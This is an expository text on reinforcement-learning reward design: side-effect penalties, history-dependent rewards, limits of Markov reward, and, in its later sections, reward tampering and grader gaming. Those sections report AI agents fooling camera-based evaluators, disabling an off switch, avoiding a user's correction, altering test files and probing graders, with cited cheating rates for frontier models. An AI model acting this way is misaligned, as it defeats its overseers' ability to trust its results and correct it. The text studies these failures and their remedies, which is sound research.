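Even when a ranking exists, turning it into rewards can go wrong. Schroeder's example is an absolute ban on lying, which becomes, roughly, an instruction to each agent to assign infinite disvalue to its own lies. Suppose a designer instead sets a finite penalty of 10 points per lie, and the agent finds that telling one lie now will prevent it from telling two later. Without discounting, the agent loses 10 points if it lies now and 20 if it doesn't, so it lies. A constraint would still forbid the first lie. With an infinite penalty, every plan that carries any risk of a lie has an expected return of minus infinity, so the agent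 can't distinguish a careful plan from a reckless one. The designer can avoid both problems by removing lying from the available actions, but only if the system can recognise a lie before the agent tells it.

### Damage that nobody thought to mention

A designer can't forbid behavior they haven't thought of. For example, someone who rewards a robot for carrying a box across a room doesn't want it to smash a vase on the way, but they may not think of vases when writing the reward.

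This goal isn't process-relevant by the same-end-state test, because the two histories end in different states, one with a broken vase. The reward leaves out the vase. But a general remedy has to consider how the state came about. A penalty for every change would also apply to the robot when the wind knocked over the vase, and the final state doesn't show whether the wind or the robot did it.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore compare the current state with another state that stands for what the agent should have left alone. At each step the agent receives

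r − β · d(s; s′)

where r is the reward for the task, s is the state after the agent's action, s′ is the comparison state, d measures how far s has departed from it, and β sets how much this matters. A penalty is more flexible than a ban. A ban on irreversible changes would stop a robot from ever making an omelette, since it can't unbreak eggs, while a penalty lets a large enough reward for the omelette outweigh the eggs.

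The obvious comparison state is the starting state, which works if only the agent ever changes anything. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a small grid world where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent's only task is to reach a goal square, which it can do equally fast with or without touching the sushi. Once the person has eaten, no action can bring the sushi back, so the agent can avoid a penalty by knocking the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. The agent blocks a change unrelated to its task because the penalty applies regardless of who caused the change.

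A second option is to compare the current state with the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent is rewarded for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent keeps being penalized after the rescue because the vase is intact. It can collect its reward, then end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break. This is called offsetting, and here it undoes the agent's own good work.

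The agent offsets partly because of how the task is rewarded. It gets 50 points for taking the vase off the belt and loses none for putting it back, just as the bicycle earned points for approaching its goal and lost none for riding away. If the designer instead gave the 50 points at the end of the run for an intact vase, the agent would lose its reward by putting the vase back. It would then gain from offsetting only if the penalties for keeping the vase totaled more than 50 points.

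Krakovna and colleagues change the comparison state instead. Their third option, adapted from work by Alexander Turner and others, is stepwise inaction, which uses the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. The agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase, at the same step as it collects the reward. At the next step, doing nothing leaves the vase safely on the floor, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. This comparison separates the agent's changes from other people's using only the previous state and a model of what happens when the agent does nothing, so it doesn't require a record of the whole history.

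The penalty can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, doing nothing would no longer save it. Computing the penalty therefore requires running the model forward from both states, assuming that the agent does nothing from then on, and comparing the two futures.

### Measuring how much the agent has changed

The designer also has to choose the measure d. One simple measure is how hard it is to get back to the comparison state. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x as the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps from x to y under the best policy for getting there, and γ is a discount factor for reachability. With γ = 1, R(x; y) is the probability of reaching y at all. The unreachability penalty is then 1 − R(s; s′). Any irreversible change receives the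 maximum penalty of 1, so once an agent has broken one vase, this penalty gives it no reason to avoid breaking more.

Relative reachability looks at all the states the agent could have reached from the comparison state, and takes the average loss:

d(s; s′) = average over all states z of max(R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0)

If a room contains three vases that the agent can break but not mend, and nothing else varies, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states, all reachable while the vases are whole. Breaking one vase makes the four states in which it is intact unreachable, so with γ = 1 the penalty is 4/8 = 0.5. Breaking a second raises the penalty to 0.75, and breaking the third raises it to 0.875.

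So the penalty does increase with the amount of damage, but less than one might hope. In a room with a hundred vases, the penalty is still 0.5 for breaking one and just under 1 for breaking all of them, because each broken vase halves the number of states that can still be reached. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value being able to reach them, which could change these proportions.

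They tried every combination of comparison state and measure on the sushi and vase worlds and on a third, where the agent has to push a box out of its way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, from which the agent can't recover it, and a slightly longer one doesn't. With discounted relative reachability, counting only losses, the agents behaved as follows:

| World | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
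|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi on a belt | Removes the sushi | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone |
| Vase on a belt | Rescues it | Rescues it, then puts it back | Rescues it |
| Box in the way | Takes the safe route | Takes the safe route | Takes the safe route |

The unreachability penalty failed in the box world with every comparison state. Moving the box is irreversible on either route, since the agent ends up on the other side of it, so both routes received the maximum penalty and the agent took the shorter one. In the sushi world, it helped that the penalty didn't distinguish between the agent's options. The agent couldn't get back to the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty was constant and gave it no reason to touch the dish.

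Relative reachability with γ = 1 also passed all three tests with the ordinary inaction comparison instead of the stepwise one, as long as it counted only losses. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so it incurs no penalty and leaves the agent nothing to offset. But this version ignores all reversible changes, however inconvenient.

These results show that the incentives exist and that the better designs remove them in three tiny worlds. They are weaker evidence that a designer could use the method elsewhere. For each penalty, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β and kept the one that scored best on a measure of what the designer really wanted, including safety. A designer who had such a measure for a real task could train the agent on it directly. The agent also had a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing, and it computed reachability between all pairs of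 states, which is impossible in large environments.

Turner and others raised a different objection to relative reachability, that being able to reach a state is a poor stand-in for what people value. Their alternative, attainable utility, measures how much an action changes the return the agent could get under a range of other reward functions. It did about as well as relative reachability in these tests. It normally penalises gains in ability as well as losses, which mattered in a fourth world, where the agent could disable its own off switch. With the inaction comparison, the agent disabled the switch under penalties that counted only losses, but not under those that also counted gains. But penalising gains can discourage the agent from making improvements that people want.

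"Doing nothing" is sometimes a poor standard of comparison. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent did nothing at any moment, the car would crash, so spilling coffee on the seats incurs no penalty relative to that outcome. Following the road would be a better standard, but the designer would then have to specify a sensible default for each task, which is the kind of work the general penalty was supposed to avoid.

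Stepwise inaction also removes the agent's reason to undo damage. Suppose an agent opens a gate to carry a box through, and sheep will escape if it stays open. The agent is penalized for the expected loss of the sheep when it opens the gate. Closing the gate afterward keeps the sheep in but doesn't cancel that penalty, because only losses count. If gains counted too, closing the gate would add a further penalty. If the comparison were with the starting state or ordinary inaction, the agent would have a reason to close the gate, since it would lose points at every later step without the sheep. The designer wants the agent to undo its damage but not its good work, and the comparison state alone doesn't distinguish the two.

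## Goals a memoryless reward cannot express, and adding history to the state

In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove show where a reward on the present state falls short, using the example of an office robot that should bring coffee only to people who have asked for it. If the robot earns a point for every delivery, it will keep bringing coffee to people who don't want any. A delivery should earn a point only if the recipient asked earlier, but the state at the moment of delivery doesn't show whether they did.

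As with the rule that square A must become clean first, the evaluator needs a memory but doesn't have to score actions.

### A logic that looks backwards

Bacchus and colleagues write such rewards in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens when. Their version refers only to the present and the past, since a reward should depend on what has actually happened. Let C mean that someone is asking for coffee, and G that coffee has just arrived. The basic formula is

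G ∧ ◇C

where ∧ means "and", and ◇C means that C is true now or was true at some earlier step. The robot earns its reward at every step where the whole formula is true.

One request on Monday would then make every delivery for the rest of the week count. To reward only the first delivery, Bacchus and colleagues use the operator S, for "since". The formula ¬G S C is true if someone has asked for coffee and none has arrived since. The robot earns the reward if G is true now and ¬G S C was true one step ago. They can also reward speed, for example by giving one point for delivery within one step of a request, another for delivery within two and another for delivery within three. A delivery that takes one step then earns three points, and one that takes three steps earns one.

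Standard planning algorithms can't use such a reward directly, because they assume that it depends only on the current state. Bacchus and colleagues therefore give an algorithm that attaches a label to each state, recording the part of the history that matters. It finds that part by working backwards. For G ∧ ◇C to be true now, coffee must have just arrived, and either someone is asking now or ◇C was already true one step ago. So the robot only has to carry forward whether ◇C is true. The algorithm has three phases:

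1. For each state, collect the formulas that might affect a later reward. The easiest choice is the reward formula and all its parts.
2. Label each possible starting state with the formulas that are true there. Then follow every possible transition, work out the label of the next state from the current one, and add the labelled state to the list if it is new.
3. If necessary, merge labelled states that differ only in ways that never affect a reward.

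In the coffee example, C and G can each be true or false, which gives four states. In the two states where someone is asking now, ◇C is true whatever happened before, so each needs only one label. The other two states each need two labels, "someone has asked" and "nobody has asked". The robot therefore has six labelled states, and the reward depends only on which one it is in. Bacchus and colleagues prove that the best policy for the labelled problem is also the best for the original one.

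In later work, the designer often specifies the memory as a finite state machine. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, call such a machine a reward machine when it specifies rewards. For a coffee delivery task, it could have two states, "nobody is waiting" and "someone is waiting". A request moves it to the second state, and a delivery in that state earns a point and moves it back to the first. Reward machines can express sequences, loops and conditions.

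Toro Icarte and colleagues also let the agent see the machine, which speeds up learning. If the robot carries a cup down the corridor when nobody is waiting, it can work out what reward the same trip would have earned if someone had been waiting, and learn from both cases at once.

This machine rewards only one delivery even if three people have asked. A designer could add internal states for two people waiting, three people waiting and so on, but a finite machine can count only up to some fixed number. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a stack to reward machines, a form of memory without a fixed limit.

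### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, ask more generally which tasks a designer can convey through a Markov reward, one without any memory of earlier steps. They consider three kinds of task:

- a set of acceptable policies, each of which should earn more than any policy outside the set
- an ordering of policies from better to worse, which may leave some pairs unranked
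- an ordering of trajectories of a fixed length, which may also leave some pairs unranked.

"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" (Abel et al., 2021) considers three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering over policies, and a partial ordering over trajectories. It proves that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward captures. In one example, an agent in a grid must always move in the same direction, but may choose which.

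A smaller example shows why. An agent alternates between states X and Y whatever it does, and in each state it chooses action 1 or action 2. The designer wants it to choose the same action in both states and doesn't mind which. (Abel and colleagues prove the opposite case, where the agent must choose different actions.) Let x₁ and x₂ be the rewards for the two actions in X, and y₁ and y₂ the rewards in Y.

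| Action in X | Action in Y | Acceptable? | Reward per round | With one bit of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes | x₁ + y₁ | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | yes | x₂ + y₂ | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | no | x₁ + y₂ | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | no | x₂ + y₁ | 0 |

The two acceptable policies together earn x₁ + x₂ + y₁ + y₂, and so do the two mixed ones. If each acceptable policy earned more than each mixed one, the first total would be larger than the second, so no choice of the four numbers works. Discounting multiplies y₁ and y₂ by γ in every row, and the totals still match. Making the reward depend on the next state doesn't help either, because the next state is always the same.

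Adding one bit of memory to the state solves the problem. The state at Y now records which action the agent took in X, and the agent gets one point at Y for repeating that action. The last column shows the result.

The failure comes from the evaluator's lack of memory. A reward on X and Y alone fails because it gives all four policies the same score. But x₁, x₂, y₁ and y₂ are rewards for actions, and they fail too, so a designer who switched from scoring states to scoring each action as it came would still be unable to express this task.

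A step in one of Abel and colleagues' proofs gives a more general reason. If a Markov reward captures a set of acceptable policies, any policy in the set can be turned into any other by changing the action in one state at a time, without leaving the set. Going from "always 1" to "always 2" this way means passing through a mixed policy, and going from "always left" to "always up" in the grid means passing through policies that turn.

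Abel and colleagues also measured how often this happens by generating random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share with a suitable reward fell as the policies in a set became less alike. Inexpressible tasks are therefore not confined to specially built examples, but these results are weak evidence of how common they are in practice, because designers don't pick their goals at random.

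Their algorithms determine whether a suitable reward exists, and produce one if it does, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the environment and the task description. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, a shorter version of the paper, Abel, Dabney and colleagues suggest using the algorithms to detect when a state description leaves out something the task requires. But the designer needs a full model of the environment and a list of the acceptable policies. That list can be very long, since even 20 states and 5 actions allow about 95 trillion policies.

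### When memory is enough

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly which goals a single number per step can express. The hypothesis in their title, due to Sutton, is that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of such numbers. They treat a goal as a preference between histories, and between gambles over histories, and start from four standard axioms of decision theory:

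- Completeness: any two gambles can be compared, if only to call them equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: combining A and B with the same third option, at the same odds, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

A classic theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern shows that preferences which satisfy these axioms have a utility function u, which gives each history a number, such that the better gamble is always the one with the higher expected utility. A reward follows at once. When step t follows history h, the designer gives the agent

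u(h followed by t) − u(h)

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history minus the utility of the empty history, because the intermediate terms cancel, as they do with bonuses from a potential function. So with unlimited memory, a single number per step can express any goal that satisfies the four axioms.

For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom. Suppose the same step t comes before two possible continuations, A and B. Then the difference in utility may shrink, but it can't change direction:

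u(t, A) − u(t, B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

where γ(t), the discount for that step, lies between 0 and 1. They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when a Markov reward with such discounts expresses them, and they have formalised the theorem in Lean.

The two-state task violates the fifth axiom. Let A be action 1 at Y, and B be action 2 at Y. After action 1 at X, the designer prefers A, so the left side is positive. After action 2 at X, the designer prefers B, so the left side is negative. But u(A) − u(B) is the same number in both cases, and multiplying it by a factor between 0 and 1 can't make it positive in one case and negative in the other.

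So if a goal breaks only the fifth axiom, the designer can repair the reward by adding history to the state. Risk aversion is a practical example. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) describe preferring a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. Economists model such preferences by giving each extra unit less utility than the one before. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no other Markov reward can reproduce such a utility curve over all the returns of the original reward. But if the state records the total earned so far, the designer can reward increases in, say, the square root of the total. The reliable policy is then worth √5, or about 2.24, and the risky one √11 / 2, or about 1.66.

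Memory doesn't help when a goal violates the independence axiom. Suppose a designer wants deliveries to be as fast as possible, provided that the probability of breaking something is at most 10%. The slow route never breaks anything and the fast route breaks something 20% of the time, so the designer prefers the slow route. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether the robot makes this delivery or does a harmless task instead. Taking the fast route would then break something only 10% of the time overall, which is allowed, so the designer now prefers it. No utility function over histories can reproduce this reversal, because the limit applies to a probability, which a single history doesn't contain. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that such preferences fall outside their definition of a goal.

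One could also say that the designer's rule is sensible and the axiom too strict. Either way, a longer log won't express it.

### Tasks about what remains possible

Another kind of goal concerns what the agent *could* do. Skalse and Abate give the example "you should always be able to return to the start state". An agent can follow this instruction without ever going back, as long as it always could. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal, a term philosophers use for facts about what is possible or necessary.

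Suppose a robot vacuum must always be able to get back to its charger. In a flat with a step down into the living room, it can get in but not out again. A designer who knows the flat can penalise entering the living room. In a flat with a ramp instead of a step, the same penalty would keep the vacuum out of a room it could safely clean. A complete record of where the vacuum has been doesn't solve this, because the two flats differ in what its next moves would do.

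Skalse and Abate prove that this is typical. For any modal task and any one known environment, some ordinary reward ranks all policies correctly, but no single ordinary reward does so in every environment unless the task only appeared to depend on what is possible. So modal tasks are an exception to the claim that a reward on states can stay the same when the environment changes.

A designer could add "the charger is within reach" to the state and reward that, but checking whether it is true in each new home takes a model of the home. Skalse and Abate think this defeats much of the purpose of reinforcement learning, since the agent is supposed to learn in places that nobody has mapped for it. The side-effect penalties that Krakovna and colleagues tested have the same difficulty because they measure which states the agent can still reach.

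Such goals may be worth the added difficulty. Skalse and Abate point out that an agent trained in a simulation to avoid unsafe states may go right up to the edge of one, and that edge may be slightly misplaced in the simulation. Telling the agent to avoid states from which it could quickly become unsafe leaves a margin for that error.

### Does memory rescue the state thesis or empty it?

With enough history in the state, a designer can express many goals as rewards on states. This doesn't rescue the strong thesis, the claim that two histories that pass through the same states always deserve the same score. The coffee robot is consistent with that thesis, since a request followed by a delivery is a different sequence of states from a delivery alone. The two-state task is a problem for it, because all four policies pass through X and Y in the same order and the designer still prefers two of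 them.

Adding one bit to Y removes the conflict, but only by making an action part of a state. Putting actions into states would remove any other conflict too. Consequentializers in ethics use a similar method to fit most moral rules, counting the act as part of its outcome.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has given an extreme version of this point. Take any policy at all, such as that of a robot which just twitches. Define a utility of 1 whenever the robot takes the action that this policy specifies for the history so far, and 0 whenever it takes another. The twitching robot collects 1 at every step, and no other policy can do better. So every policy is optimal for some utility function over histories. (If a run can end early, a robot might gain by departing from the policy once to keep the run going. Giving it nothing after its first departure closes this gap.)

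Shah was arguing against the idea that rationality axioms alone show that advanced AI will pursue goals. A common argument for that idea involves someone who pays a penny to swap tea for coffee, another to swap coffee for juice and a third to swap juice for tea. This person has wasted three pennies if they care only about the drink and the money, but they may also care about the history, perhaps because they enjoy swapping drinks, and then the pennies were well spent. We can't tell from the swaps that they made a mistake unless we first limit what they might care about.

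Grace (2021) replies in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that behaviour isn't coherent just because an outsider can rationalise it, since coherence depends on the agent's actual preferences. This is a fair point about agents that have preferences. Someone who only wants a drink, and keeps paying to go round in a circle, is making a mistake even if an observer can't prove it. But every policy maximises *some* utility over histories, so saying that a policy does this still doesn't distinguish it from any other.

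Shah's construction is also of no use to a designer, who would need to know the right action after every possible history to write down the utility function. One could call it a score on very detailed states, but it is the most demanding form of action-based evaluation. It lacks two of the advantages used to argue for scoring results, that the designer needn't know the best method and that the score still works when the environment changes.

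So the strong thesis needs a state description fixed in advance, as does Abel and colleagues' theorem. In an appendix, they consider the objection that a reward on histories would express the missing tasks. They reply that they take the environment's states as given; without that assumption, they would have much less to prove.

A state description fixed in advance can include some memory. With one extra bit for "someone is waiting", it still treats an enormous number of different histories as equivalent, including every route the robot might take to the coffee machine, whereas a full log treats no two histories as equivalent. It is therefore better to ask how much history a goal needs than whether the goal is "really" about states. Many ordinary goals that depend on the past need very little, which is encouraging for the weak thesis, the default preference for scoring states.

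### Records that are already in the world

A defender of state-based evaluation might say that designers needn't add history to the state, because the world already contains it. If someone records every event in a logbook as it happens, any preference about how events unfold can become a preference about what the logbook contains many years later. Real records of this kind include ballot papers, consent forms, bank statements and people's memories, and nobody could alter all of them consistently without being noticed.

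This argument leaves out whether the book is accurate and who can alter it. At one extreme, the agent can alter the book and its score depends on what the book finally contains, so it can do whatever it likes and then write in the right events. This is an ordinary goal about a future state, and it no longer has much to do with how events unfolded. At the other extreme, nobody can alter the book and it is always accurate. The score then does depend on the history, and the book is just how the evaluator finds out about it, so calling this a preference about the future state of a book would be a little misleading.

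Another defence of state-based evaluation appeals to physics. If the laws of physics can be run backwards, an exact description of every particle today determines everything that happened before, so a ranking of histories is in principle a ranking of present states. But no evaluator could use this ranking, because it would depend on the positions of atoms in a way that nobody could write down or measure.

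Actual records fall between the two kinds of logbook, so an evaluator that relies on them has to protect them. If the coffee robot can add entries to the list of requests, it can order a coffee in someone's name, deliver it and earn the reward. It also matters whether the memory is kept only in the evaluator or is visible to the agent. In the two-state task, an evaluator could remember the last action without showing it to the agent, and the agent could still do well by always choosing action 1. The coffee robot, however, needs to see the record to tell whether a delivery is wanted.

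### What the memory costs

Adding history makes the state space larger, so finding a good policy takes more work. Bacchus and colleagues show that a reward formula of length L requires at most 2^L labels for each state. Some goals do need exponentially many labels. For example, to reward a delivery made exactly n steps after a request, the robot has to remember whether anyone made a request at each of the last n steps. This can take 2ⁿ labels, which is more than a million for n = 20.

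A small change to the goal can greatly reduce how much the robot has to remember. Few customers would notice if the designer instead rewarded a delivery made *within* 20 steps of a request, but the robot would then only have to remember how long ago the latest request was, and about 20 labels are enough for that.

Keeping a complete log creates more states than any other way of adding history. Twenty steps with four possible actions allow about a trillion action sequences, even before counting other events. Each history leads to a different logged state, so an agent that treats each logged state separately can never use what it learned in one history to act better in another. Written reasoning has the same problem because its state is the whole text so far. Recording this much detail therefore makes learning impractical, and it also leaves the strong thesis without content.

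Memory can also make the effects of measurement errors last longer. A faulty sensor reading affects a reward on the present state for only one step, but with memory it can affect the reward at every later step. Suppose the coffee robot's microphone wrongly reports a request on 1% of steps. After 100 steps with no real requests, the probability of at least one false report is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Under the formula G ∧ ◇C, a single false report makes every later delivery count, while under the version with "since" it makes only one unwanted delivery count. Unreliable event reports are also a problem when designers infer the machine from data instead of writing it themselves, which is the case *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) addresses.

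## When the measured state is not the real one, and approval of actions as a remedy

When a microphone garbles a request, the error is random. Errors matter more when the agent can cause them, because it can then cause the ones that raise its score.

No evaluator scores the world directly. Scoring a state involves three things:

- the real state, such as how clean the floor is
- the record, meaning whatever evidence of that state reaches the evaluator, such as a picture from a camera on the ceiling
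- the verdict, meaning the score that the evaluator works out from the record.

The designer cares about the real state, but the agent learns from an evaluation of that state. Russell and Norvig warn in *Intelligent Agents* against relying on an agent's opinion of its own performance. The warning applies to people too, since some who fail to win a Nobel Prize decide they never really wanted one. A ceiling camera can check a robot vacuum's work without relying on the vacuum's opinion, but the camera is part of the vacuum's environment, so the vacuum may be able to tamper with it.

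Suppose the vacuum runs for 1,000 steps and earns one point per step for each square that looks clean in the camera's picture. Cleaning both squares promptly earns 1,996 points. If the vacuum can hang a photograph of a clean floor in front of the camera in one step, it earns nothing for the first picture and 2 points for each of the other 999, for a total of 1,998. A planner compares futures by their scores, so here it would choose to change the record, which scores slightly higher than cleaning. If hanging the photograph took three steps, it would earn 1,994 points and cleaning would score higher, at least until new dirt started to appear.

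Scoring actions also relies on records. A vacuum that earns points for sucking might find a way to set off the sensor on its motor without sucking. So the problem isn't specific to states, although one way of scoring actions helps with it.

An agent can also exploit a record without planning to. In 2017, Paul Christiano and others trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using people's judgments of which of two short video clips looked better. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp it. People judged as well as they could, but the clips were two-dimensional, so training reinforced whatever looked like a grasp.

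### Which paths lead to a reward

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use diagrams to work out when an agent has a reason to interfere with its own scoring. An arrow from one item to another means that the first can affect the second. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would raise its reward. This requires a path of arrows from one of its actions, through the event, to a reward. If no such path exists, the agent doesn't have that goal, however capable it is. Finding a path shows only that the goal is possible.

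The designer wants the agent to earn reward by changing the world, but there are often two other ways to get it. The agent might change the measured state without changing the real one to match, as when a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived. It might also alter the reward function, which is usually a program on some computer, or interfere with the corrections that people often make to that program as they go along.

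Everitt and colleagues illustrate the second path with a grid containing rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds in the goal area, but by mistake the reward function starts out rewarding rocks and penalising diamonds. Walking past the user corrects it. The agent can also change the settings itself by stepping on certain squares. What happens depends on how the agent evaluates its plans:

| How the agent evaluates a plan | What it does |
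|---|---|
| By the reward it will actually receive | Changes the settings so that both rocks and diamonds count, then collects both |
| By its present reward function, allowing for the effect of later corrections on its behaviour | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| By its present reward function, ignoring the effect of later corrections | Leaves the settings alone, lets the user correct it and collects diamonds |

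An agent that judges its plans by its present reward function has no reason to inflate the reward, since a more generous function later wouldn't make a plan look better now. But an agent that foresees a correction can still expect it to spoil the plan. The agent in the last row behaves well because it falsely assumes, when planning, that its future self will keep pursuing its present aim.

These results hold only if the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read the function, for example, an agent might change it to persuade them that it will cooperate.

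As a remedy for tampering with the record, Everitt and colleagues examine Bill Hibbard's proposal to base the reward on the agent's *beliefs* about the world instead of its latest observation. In another version of the grid, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds over its own camera lens, which increases its reward if the reward is for visible diamonds. But the agent also has a model that predicts what it will see next, including what it would see if the pictures came off. Tracking where the real diamonds are helps the model make these predictions. A reward based on the agent's beliefs about the real diamonds would not count the pictures.

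This looks like exactly what Russell and Norvig advise against. It differs because the agent's beliefs have to predict its observations, so the agent isn't free to believe whatever is pleasant. The agent must also plan in a way that gives it no reason to change its predictive model. The reward function, in turn, has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent could earn reward by forming beliefs that the function misinterprets.

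Everitt and colleagues also show that if a fixed policy can reliably do the task, there is a reward function over the whole history of actions and observations that avoids tampering with the record. They prove this with a reward given only for following that policy. In the grid, the agent earns reward if it steps up, steps right and stops. This has the same drawback as Shah's twitching robot, because a designer who knew the right moves could program them directly.

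None of these remedies helps when the record is accurate but the reward function misjudges it. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, which they call gaming.

### Tests that pass and tasks left undone

Both problems occur when AI agents write software. The real state is whether the program does what the user wanted, the record is a list of test results, and the verdict is usually the share of tests passed. An agent can write a program that handles only the tested cases, which leaves the record accurate but too narrow, or it can change the tests.

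Højmark and colleagues collect some evidence on how common this is. Intermediate versions of o3, which OpenAI released in 2025, looked for information about their grader or opened the grading program in up to a third of samples. They took a final action aimed at the grader in 39–42% of transcripts. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model it had tested with one standard set of agent software. A monitor of the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading.

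These figures show that the problem persisted in leading models into 2026, but they don't show a trend because they measure different things. The o3 figures are for tests built to bring the behaviour out, METR can count only the cheating it detects, and awareness of a grader isn't cheating.

### Later versions side more with the grader

A model can game one kind of test out of habit, without any general interest in graders. To distinguish habit from such an interest, Højmark and colleagues reused the method of their promise experiment, which changes what a model believes its grader wants. They applied it to three choices of programming style that have no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks.

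The researchers' first attempts failed because they trained models on invented documents that described only one authority's preference, and the models generalized that preference to other authorities. A model that adopts the grader's style under these conditions may just be following the user's presumed preference. The researchers therefore gave two authorities opposing preferences in the documents and trained a second copy of the model with the preferences swapped. The difference between the copies shows which authority the model follows.

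They compared the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented EU law. They trained 36 copies of each of four versions of o3 from the same training run, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three style choices and two directions. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other three. When the grader wasn't one of the pair, the difference changed little, so the later versions hadn't just become more responsive to whatever the documents described. On two of the four main evaluations, though, the increase in siding with the grader was smaller and less certain.

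In the promise experiment, the late version broke its promise about as often before any training on documents as it did after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task. Its behavior changed much more when it learned that the grader rewards honesty, after which it usually kept its promise. A second test, where the model had to choose between falsifying a report and facing bad consequences, gave a similar pattern.

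Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks, rewarding only accepted solutions. Both had learned to alter the test files. On one style choice, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned altering tests, so the models had evidently learned something broader than how to alter them.

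The trend over training comes from one run of one family of models, mostly on short tasks, and Højmark and colleagues had to revise the method many times before it gave reliable results. Still, it suggests that outcome rewards can teach a model to aim for a favorable verdict instead of the real state, and this may not show in the model's scores while the verdict and the real state agree.

*Reward Function Design*, an essay on what rewards might produce less ruthless agents, argues that the problem affects every reward based only on visible actions or states of the world. In training, a penalty for lying looks the same as a penalty for getting caught lying, so the essay predicts that a capable agent will eventually learn to avoid only getting caught. The argument mainly concerns a hypothetical AI that learns as a brain does, and the essay extends it to language models only if most of their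 ability comes from reinforcement learning. The o3 results fit the prediction but are far from enough to establish it. The essay proposes instead that the reward depend partly on what is going on inside the agent. Like Hibbard's proposal, this requires someone to interpret the agent's thoughts correctly.

### Asking before the action

Another response, which Christiano proposed in 2014 as approval-directed agents, is to evaluate actions before they are taken. *Approval directed agents* describes a human, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. For each available action, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate it after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

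This is action-based evaluation, but it doesn't reward a fixed list of behaviours. Hugh can rate an action highly because he expects good results from it. If the vacuum worked this way, its owner would rate "suck" highly on a dirty square, "move" highly on a clean one, and "hang a photograph in front of the camera" very low. Later pictures of a spotless floor wouldn't affect these ratings, so the vacuum would gain nothing from producing them.

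Arthur could also get a higher rating by changing Hugh's standards. An ideal approval-directed agent does not try to, because it chooses actions based on how Hugh would rate them rather than the rating he will eventually give. A real agent has to learn from the ratings he actually gives, which its actions may already have affected.

### Feedback on an action the agent didn't take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple way to separate the action an agent takes from the action the overseer evaluates. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the overseer about the other. Training then uses the answer to adjust only the probability of the action the agent asked about.

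Suppose the agent can work, which the overseer rates 1, or tamper, which the overseer rates 0. Tampering adds 10 to whatever rating comes back. If the agent currently chooses each half the time, the average ratings are:

| What the agent asks about | Average rating for "work" | Average rating for "tamper" |
|---|---|---|
| The action it has just taken | 1 | 10 |
| A separately drawn action | 6 | 5 |

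In the second row, tampering still inflates the ratings, but by an average of 5 for both actions, because the action the agent takes is independent of the one it asks about. The true difference of 1 therefore remains, and training favours work. Uesato and colleagues prove that tampering does not change the average update as long as it shifts the ratings of all actions by the same amount.

They think this condition is too strict for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which specifically raise their own ratings. For example, an assistant might persuade its user that persuasion is good. Asking about a separately drawn action doesn't remove the reward for doing this.

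For their main experiment, they used a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, and the agent can push the blocks. They counted an episode as tampered with if the stored feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. The policy-gradient versions of their method compare with the alternatives as follows:

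| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
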